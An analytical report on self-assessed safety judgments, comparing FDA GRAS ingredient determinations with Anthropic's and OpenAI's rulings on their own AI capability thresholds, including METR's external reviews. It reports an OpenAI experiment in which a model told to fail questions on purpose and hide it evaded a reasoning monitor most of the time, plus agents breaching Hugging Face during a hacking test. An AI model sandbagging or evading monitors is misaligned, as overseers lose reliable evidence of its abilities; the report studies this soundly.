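If the FDA's questions become difficult, a company can withdraw its notice and still sell the ingredient (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023, *Out of balance*). Selling an ingredient that does not meet the standard is illegal, but the FDA would have to take action to stop the sale.

The FDA had closed 1,215 notices by March 2025, according to the economic analysis of its latest reform proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). It sent "no questions" letters for 961 (79%) and "insufficient basis" letters for 23 (2%). Companies withdrew the other 231 (19%). Withdrawals outnumber rejections ten to one, as we would expect if companies withdraw when they see a rejection coming. Some companies may have withdrawn for innocent reasons, such as needing time to collect missing data.

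### Who made the judgments

Neltner and colleagues (2013, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) studied conflicts of interest by examining who had judged the ingredients safe in 451 notices from 1997 to 2012. Matouskova and colleagues did the same for 403 notices from 2015 to 2020.

| Who judged the ingredient safe | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% | 30% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer hired | 13.3% | 13% |
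| An expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or a consulting firm | 64.3% | 57% |

In the earlier period, no standing panel selected by a third party made any of the judgments. The same experts also served repeatedly. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 panels included at least one of the ten busiest members. In the later period, seven people filled 46% of the 732 panel seats.

In 2017 the FDA published draft advice on avoiding conflicts of interest. It recommended, for example, that people who organize a panel should not sit on it. Matouskova and colleagues found no panel from 2018 to 2020 that followed the FDA's recommendations. At one consulting firm, a managing partner often sat on panels the firm had organized.

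An expert who often rejected ingredients would probably get less of this work, just as a strict auditor in Gujarat would have lost clients. But repeated hiring does not prove bias, because there may be few toxicologists who specialize in food ingredients, and a company has good reason to want one who knows what the FDA will ask. Neltner worked on both studies, and the later one calls for mandatory notices, but anyone can check its counts against the public notices.

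### Ingredients the FDA never heard about

These figures cover only the ingredients that companies chose to report. A 2011 study, based on industry interviews and a review of public notices, estimated that companies were also using about 1,000 unreported ingredients in human food, not counting flavors. The FDA treats this estimate as a minimum in its analysis and assumes a range of 1,000 to 3,000 for human and animal food together, though the upper figure is a guess. If the midpoint of 2,000 is right, companies have reported only about 40% of the ingredients they have declared safe.

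Flavors add to the total. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade group, has its own expert panel, which evaluated 3,016 substances. FDA regulations authorize 1,256 of them as flavors and prohibit 20. Companies use the other 1,740 based on the panel's judgment.

The unreported ingredients may have weaker evidence than the reported ones. *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule* (Harrison and Smith, 2026) cites an FDA estimate that a full notice takes about 180 hours to prepare. An unfavorable reply from the FDA can alarm retailers and attract lawsuits, so companies with weak evidence take the greatest risk by filing. But some companies may have skipped the notice because they thought their ingredient was too ordinary to need one.

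### Tara flour

In spring 2022 Daily Harvest, a food delivery company, sold a frozen lentil and leek dish containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. Customers soon reported stomach pain, jaundice and liver damage, and the company recalled the dish on 23 June. By October the FDA had received 393 reports of illness, including 133 hospitalizations. William Marler, a lawyer for 339 of the victims, estimated in his *Letter to Deputy Commissioner Jones* (2023) that about 470 people fell ill. More than 40 had their gallbladders removed.

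It is unclear whether anyone had judged the flour safe. A mill in Peru made it, a Colorado company imported it and a Minnesota manufacturer put it in the dish. None of them had sent the FDA a notice. In *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the flour as an ingredient sold under a company's own GRAS conclusion. But Marler reports in *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026) that the FDA asked for records of one and received none. Harrison and Smith, who advise food companies, also write that the FDA found no sign of such a conclusion.

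The mill had tested the flour's toxicity only once, by feeding it to rats for six weeks, according to Marler's letter. The FDA later reviewed an unpublished rat study, apparently the same one, and found the doses and duration insufficient. Someone in the supply chain may also have made an honest but careless mistake, confusing the flour with tara gum, a thickener with a well-established safety record that is made from the same seeds.

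In May 2024, almost two years after the recall, the FDA announced that tara flour was not GRAS and that food containing it was illegal, because the agency lacked evidence that the flour was safe. It had not established that the flour was harmful, and it said in the announcement that it had found no evidence that the flour caused the outbreak.

Other evidence does point to the flour. People reported similar symptoms after drinking another company's smoothie, and according to Marler's letter, the only ingredient the two products shared was tara flour from the same mill. Two people who drank the smoothie had liver injuries again when they drank more of it. Some researchers have suggested that baikiain, an amino acid in the flour, damages the liver. Others found the metal gadolinium in a separate sample and suggested accidental contamination. If contamination was the cause, even a careful safety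 review of the flour itself might have missed the problem.

The tara flour case is mainly evidence that an ingredient can reach consumers without any documented judgment of its safety, and only weak evidence that companies make biased judgments about safety.

### How often the judgments are wrong

Conflicts of interest are a reason to expect bias, but they do not show how often makers declare unsafe ingredients safe. Researchers could compare German banks' estimates with later defaults, but nobody systematically records the harm done by individual food ingredients.

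The lentil dish attracted attention because hundreds of people became seriously ill soon after eating the same product. A slower, more common harm would be much harder to notice. Suppose 10 million people eat an ingredient that raises their yearly risk of a heart attack from 2 in 1,000 to 2.1 in 1,000. The ingredient would cause 1,000 extra heart attacks a year, but no doctor could tell them apart from the 20,000 that would have happened anyway. In its analysis, the FDA acknowledges that it lacks the data to quantify the benefits of stricter rules, and asks the public for information on illness and deaths from wrongly classified ingredients.

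The agency's replies to notices are a partial substitute. The agency found the evidence insufficient in 2% of completed cases, or 21% if withdrawn notices are counted as failures. But a notice can fail because a study is missing, even if the ingredient is harmless. The failure rate could also be higher among ingredients that companies never reported.

FDA regulations take a position on 1,276 of the substances the industry panel evaluated, and the 20 prohibited flavors make up 1.6% of these. The count does not show whether the panel or the FDA judged each substance first, or whether any of the 20 harmed anyone.

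Panels with conflicts of interest may also stop some bad ingredients. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle pointed out in *A Threat to Scientific Integrity* (2013) that the FDA would never learn of an ingredient that a panel had rejected.

In a more direct test, toxicologists neither chosen nor paid by the makers would review the evidence for a random sample of unreported ingredients. Nobody can draw that sample today because no complete list of these ingredients exists.

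### The industry's defense

Manufacturers can point to tara gum, a safe ingredient that companies brought to market without waiting for an overstretched agency. The International Food Additives Council, a trade group, told FoodNavigator-USA (2024) that suppliers had sold the gum on the basis of their own GRAS conclusions. A journal published an expert panel's review of the gum in 1993. The FDA never formally listed it as GRAS, but the agency's 2024 memo on tara flour described the gum's safety as well established. But an industry group would naturally choose a success, and one success does not show how often companies are right.

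Harrison and Smith argue that the FDA's main problem is weak enforcement. The agency knew that companies were putting delta-8 THC, an intoxicating compound related to the one in cannabis, into food. It concluded that this was unsafe, but only sent warning letters. This is a fair criticism of how the FDA uses the information it has, but it doesn't address ingredients the agency has never heard of.

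Companies also risk lawsuits and recalls if an ingredient makes people ill. This gives them a strong reason to avoid ingredients that cause sudden, obvious illness, but a weaker reason to look for slow harms that nobody could trace to a product.

### The 2026 proposal and state laws

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered the FDA to explore rules to "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", as quoted in Mondaq's *Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations* (2025). The rule the FDA proposed in August 2026 is narrower. Companies would have to notify the FDA of most ingredients they declare safe, but could sell those ingredients before and during its review. At a webinar in October, officials repeated that GRAS ingredients would still not need approval before sale, according to Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in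 push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

For ingredients already on sale, companies could use a shorter form during the first year, stating what the ingredient is, how they use it and whether it was already on the market. Marler objects that the form would not require the safety evidence. The FDA considered requiring full notices for these ingredients too, and estimated that this would raise the rule's total cost from about $10.5 million to $31.1 million a year over ten years.

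A company that sent no notice would face no automatic penalty, but the FDA would consider the omission when choosing which ingredients to review. Harrison and Smith expect careful companies to comply and those with the weakest evidence to stay silent. Marler, who supports the rule, agrees that it would not have kept the lentil dish off the market. The rule would still give the FDA a much fuller list of ingredients to check.

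The agency may struggle to use that list. It expects about 2,570 short forms, almost twice the number of submissions it had filed in the previous 27 years. Harrison and Smith note that it has also lost many staff recently.

The rule may also fail in court. In 2016 the FDA agreed that it had no express legal authority to require notices, and it now relies on its general power to make rules to enforce food law. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, and Marler expects the first mandatory notices in 2029 at the earliest.

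Some states have acted on their own. The California Food Safety Act bans certain additives from food made or sold in the state. Its sponsor, Jesse Gabriel, called GRAS a "loophole in federal law", according to Food Safety Magazine's *Tara Flour Determined Not GRAS as FDA Steps Up Postmarket Reviews* (2024). Such a ban works only for ingredients that legislators know about. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill aimed at GRAS ingredients and other additives.

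## Anthropic's judgment of whether its AI-research threshold was crossed

Unlike an American food company, which can judge the safety of its own ingredients in private, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, publishes its judgments of its own risk and much of the reasoning behind them. Its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI makes the company's research roughly twice as fast. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. On 10 November, in a filing for its public share offering, it stated that it had met the threshold.

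### Who decides that a threshold is met

Several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds for the most severe risks from their models. Anthropic voluntarily adopted its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026.

The rewritten policy has four thresholds. Two concern AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them. The fourth concerns AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic applies this one mainly to AI research, because faster progress there could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

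Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

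Anthropic does not have to stop development if it crosses the AI-research threshold. It plans instead to start ambitious security projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, and publish what it finds, subject to external review. It commits to delaying development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A low estimate still spares Anthropic work and unwelcome attention, but the benefit is less direct than for a bank, which can hold less capital when it estimates a lower risk of default.

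Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that assesses the catastrophic risks from its models and discusses whether it has crossed any thresholds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts write the report. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, see the report after that decision. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

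The chief executive and the scaling officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The same two people can therefore influence both the wording of a threshold and the judgment of whether Anthropic has crossed it.

### What doubled progress means

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and find more efficient algorithms. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. The pace has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two normal years. Because gains compound, that is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. In general, if a normal year multiplies capabilities by g, a year at s times the normal pace multiplies them by gˢ.

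AI that helps with research mainly improves algorithms. If computing power still grew only threefold in a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that making researchers faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. This is why Anthropic warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

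### Three wordings in five months

Anthropic changed its definition of the AI-research threshold twice between February and July. The table compares the February wording with the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4.

| Version | What Anthropic must find | Baseline | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (24 February) | A model could fit two years of progress into one | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Not mentioned |
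| 3.1 (2 April) | It observes or expects doubled progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | The rate it would expect without significant help from AI | The trend "could lead to" it |
| 3.4 (8 July) | The same as in April | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help | The trend "seems likely to lead to" it |

The April version also counted the threshold as met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This addition probably made little difference, since models that could do so would almost certainly have passed the February test too.

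The new baseline matters more, but it could make the threshold easier or harder to meet. Suppose capabilities grew ninefold a year in 2018–2024. The February test would then have required 81-fold growth in a year. The April test would have required 225-fold growth if progress without AI's help would by now have risen to 15-fold a year, or 25-fold if it would have slowed to fivefold. The April wording also required Anthropic to observe or expect faster progress, whereas the February wording required only that a model could produce it. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to match its original intent.

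The July change made the threshold harder to meet. Anything that passes July's two baselines also passes April's one, but something can pass April's without passing both of July's. The change also replaced "could" with "seems likely to", which is a stronger condition.

Anthropic explained that it did not want the threshold to apply when overall progress was steady or slowing. Suppose capabilities used to grow ninefold a year without AI. Good ideas have since become scarcer, and growth would now be only threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. That counts as doubled progress against April's baseline, even though growth is no faster than before. Excluding this case is reasonable, because Anthropic intends the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress. But the new wording also excludes some real accelerations. A rise from ninefold to 40-fold growth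 would not count, because it is well short of the 81-fold growth that doubling requires.

The timing looks convenient, because the July version took effect a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the August risk report. However, Anthropic listed the change in the policy's changelog and in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The change also probably didn't affect the August verdict. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, which is essentially the comparison the April version used.

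### A missing answer in the February survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to fully automate such research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model.

METR reviewed this part of the report in May and concluded that the evidence did not support the rating. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, even though the February threshold was about acceleration.

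METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release suggested that the model could not do the work. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any field. Without it, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

The miscounted answer presumably favored the low rating, but one mistake could easily be carelessness. People may also check a figure less carefully when it comes out as they hoped, as may have happened with the spreadsheet errors in JPMorgan's risk model. It is more telling that Anthropic accepted a weak survey as support for a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR also wrote an updated review that anticipated the changes. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did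 not adequately support its conclusion.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August it was much less clear whether the threshold had been crossed. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were no longer informative because the models had reached the top of the scale. The post reports a new rating of "low" for automated research, one step above February's.

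The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

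METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a speed-up of two, and that difference is far too small to measure.

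METR did not conclude that Anthropic's verdict was wrong. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

The wording of the public report is the clearest sign of under-reporting in this case, though a mild one. Anthropic told the public "not yet", but its evidence supported "probably not, but quite possibly". Publishing the figures behind the estimate might have helped a competitor, but admitting that the answer was uncertain seems less likely to have done so.

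### How wide the estimate is

METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up, for October instead of July. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In the policy's example, those multiples correspond to growth of 17-fold and 729-fold a year, so the range runs from a modest speed-up to one far beyond the threshold.

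The public part of the evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

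The choice of baseline adds uncertainty. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it is. This matters because the July wording requires progress to be twice as fast as it was in the company's fastest extended period without significant help from AI.

METR was more confident about some of the causes. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It attributed roughly 80% of the increase by October to AI, though it called that a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

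Other measures gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. On Cotra's reasoning, that is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, and METR gave the polls little weight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

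The uncertainty gives Anthropic wide discretion. An honest company could have reported in August that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not, and outsiders could not have refuted either answer.

### What METR could see and publish

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. It did not ask to use the models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR alone decided its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could remove non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material affected the findings.

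Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

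Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes its research faster would be valuable to rivals, and a faster race could be dangerous. But a company hiding an embarrassing number could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell which motive Anthropic has.

An earlier METR review, done in October under different terms, examined another of the four threats. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, and none of these changes affected their conclusions.

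Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made its monitoring seem weaker than the public evidence suggested. In all three reviews, METR accepted the level of risk but criticized the evidence for it or how Anthropic presented it.

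METR's independence is open to dispute. Anthropic chooses its external reviewers, although its policy requires the trust to approve the choice. The policy also rules out reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic or whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR states on its website that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. It needs both for its research, and a developer could withdraw them after a harsh review.

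METR published a finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold and disclosed that it could not show most of its evidence, which counts against the suspicion that it was shielding the company. But its work was not a fully independent measurement, because Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied all the internal data. Reviewers could check Anthropic's reasoning much better than they could find information the company had not recorded or had declined to share.

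### Judgments against Anthropic's own interest

Some of Anthropic's judgments made it look less safe. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It did so while noting that the evidence could still plausibly have supported the lower rating, so it did not always use its discretion to look safer.

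Anthropic also disclosed failures that outsiders would probably not have discovered. For eleven months it had not noticed a gap in the automated filters meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It raised its rating for that risk as well. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of such reports, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had volunteered a lot of alarming information, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

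These disclosures probably harmed Anthropic less than a comparable admission would harm a bank, since neither rating rose above "low" or forced the company to withdraw a product. They are still evidence that Anthropic does not generally conceal such information. The external reviews are also evidence of this, because the policy required one at this stage only if the trust asked for it.

Honest error could also explain some of the caution in August. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, although METR gains nothing from a low figure. He also notes that Anthropic published higher estimates in the autumn: at least 1.5 in the document accompanying one new model and about 1.7 in another.

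### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic quickly changed its view in its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to investors. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended version, on 2 November, it added that it had missed one in the past. It also stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

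Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She relied on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the hidden evidence, and her argument concerned October, so it does not contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing in July. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration. Cotra's argument that it could compound very rapidly is a forecast.

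On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again and stated that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

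Relying on expectations is sensible for a warning threshold. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has been done, so a company that waits for them will act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not state which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish.

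By November, Anthropic had three more months of evidence and had just been through METR's assessment, so the change from August does not prove that the August verdict was biased. But the penalties for understatement also differed between the two documents. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus, whereas a company that understates an acceleration in a risk report mainly risks criticism. Investors may also welcome news that a company's research is speeding up, so the admission could also have helped Anthropic.

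It is still unclear what the determination requires of Anthropic, which wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy requires external review when a risk report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its research meets the threshold, but not that any particular model does. If it keeps to that distinction, it could argue that its next report does not require external review.

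## How OpenAI and Google have classified their own models

OpenAI rates each new model separately, whereas Anthropic's November statement applied to its research as a whole. In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating for cybersecurity, though the evidence might have supported a milder one. It also concluded in July and again in September that its best model did not speed up AI research enough to reach a level below the highest. Both conclusions relied on tests that measure only part of what the written definition covers.

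### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, which means the model significantly increases an existing danger. If a model reaches the Critical level by creating a new kind of danger, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

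OpenAI staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, can accept the results or ask for deeper testing. The scores do not bind the group, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's sales and launch dates, makes the final decision to approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

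OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay stricter than that developer and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The table shows OpenAI's ratings in the second half of 2026. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documents that accompanied those models, and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

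| Model | Date | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Critical | High | Below High |

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In July OpenAI ruled out this classification for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had failed to build a working attack of the most serious kind on any of the software in its tests.

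OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. By 1 September, it had stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted this score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

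OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account in less than 12 hours.

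OpenAI chose the stricter rating for Astra, though it could have found reasons to choose a lower one. The first condition refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI describes its own experts' tests on only two. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

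OpenAI also had reasons to be strict. Agents taking one of its hacking tests had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but a second incident with a model that OpenAI had rated too low would have been very damaging. Hacking ability is also hard to understate for long, since an attack either works or doesn't, and outsiders can try the model themselves. The rating may also have helped advertise the model's power. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentioned it in the headline.

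### How a Critical model reached the public

OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model is that it must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, the company paused only part of its work. It stopped certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In August it paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and it held back one large training run until 28 August.

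OpenAI announced in the post of 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI can fairly argue that it had treated Astra as possibly Critical since early August and used the time to prepare. But because the formal rating came only when the safeguards were ready, the rule about halting development had almost no time to apply.

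OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Neither the August nor the September announcement mentions an update or sets out a general standard for Critical models that outsiders could compare Astra's safeguards against. The system card summarizes an internal report on the safeguards but leaves out details that might help attackers.

The safeguards did limit what the public received. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack, while a version for approved security professionals completed 92%. OpenAI also released the model to customers in stages, starting with a limited set of organizations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

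OpenAI also extended its monitoring for unauthorized actions to customers' use of Astra, which took significant computing power. The rating delayed Astra by several weeks and raised its running costs somewhat, but OpenAI could still sell it. A developer has less reason to understate a danger when it can still sell the model than when the rating would prevent the sale.

### A research engineer for every researcher

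A model is High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. To test this directly, OpenAI would have to estimate how much more its researchers achieve with the model than they did in 2024. The July card gives no such estimate in its section on self-improvement.

Instead, the card reports five sets of tests in which the model works alone. In one, it has to solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. The others ask it to:

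- speed up code for OpenAI's own hardware
- train a small language model faster
- improve an existing model within five hours, using one processor
- solve data-science competitions.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than earlier models, but OpenAI had reasonable grounds for placing it below High. The model left some bugs unsolved. When improving other models, it often fell back on a few strategies and could not reliably carry out a complete plan. Training a small model is also weak evidence of being able to run one of OpenAI's largest projects. The card also reports METR's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but full automation is the test for Critical, not High.

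It is unclear how the five sets of scores led to the ruling. The card gives a pass mark for each of its biology tests, such as 54% for one on laboratory protocols, but its text gives none for the self-improvement tests. OpenAI had also replaced its older self-improvement tests for this launch, saying that models were reaching the top of one and that another contained some problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. Those are good reasons to change a test, but replacing it does not show whether a model got top marks because the test was too easy or because the model had become as capable as the test was meant to detect.

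In September GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was below its threshold for High but did not state the threshold in the card's text. The score is also imprecise because the test has so few bugs. If they are a random sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers face, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be from 63% to 88%. The definition suggests a comparison with a mid-career engineer, but neither card's text includes how many of the bugs such an engineer would solve.

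### A different burden of proof

OpenAI was more cautious about the other two dangers. In July it rated its models High for biology as a precaution, although it suspected that two of the three tests the models had passed were now too easy. In August it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not apply a similar precaution to self-improvement in either card.

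There is an innocent explanation for the difference. If OpenAI underestimates a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, it may give strangers a dangerous tool. A model that speeds up OpenAI's research does so mainly inside the company, where OpenAI has more time to notice and respond.

OpenAI also had little to gain from the low rating. The only safeguard the framework specifies for High self-improvement is strong security controls, which these models already needed because of their biology and cybersecurity ratings. A High rating might still have been unwelcome, because in the framework OpenAI treats it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and expects significant progress on large safety investments by then.

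A low rating is also reliable only if the model tried its best on the tests. OpenAI told Astra to fail some questions on purpose and hide it. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it hid its abilities in the real tests, but the result does make a low score weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a high score.

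### The first High rating for self-improvement

GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement eleven weeks after OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra below that level. The earlier rulings may still have been correct, because GPT-6.2 Astra was a newer model. But if these abilities grow gradually, GPT-6 Astra was probably close to the threshold in September, and the statement that it "does not reach" High gave readers little idea of how close.

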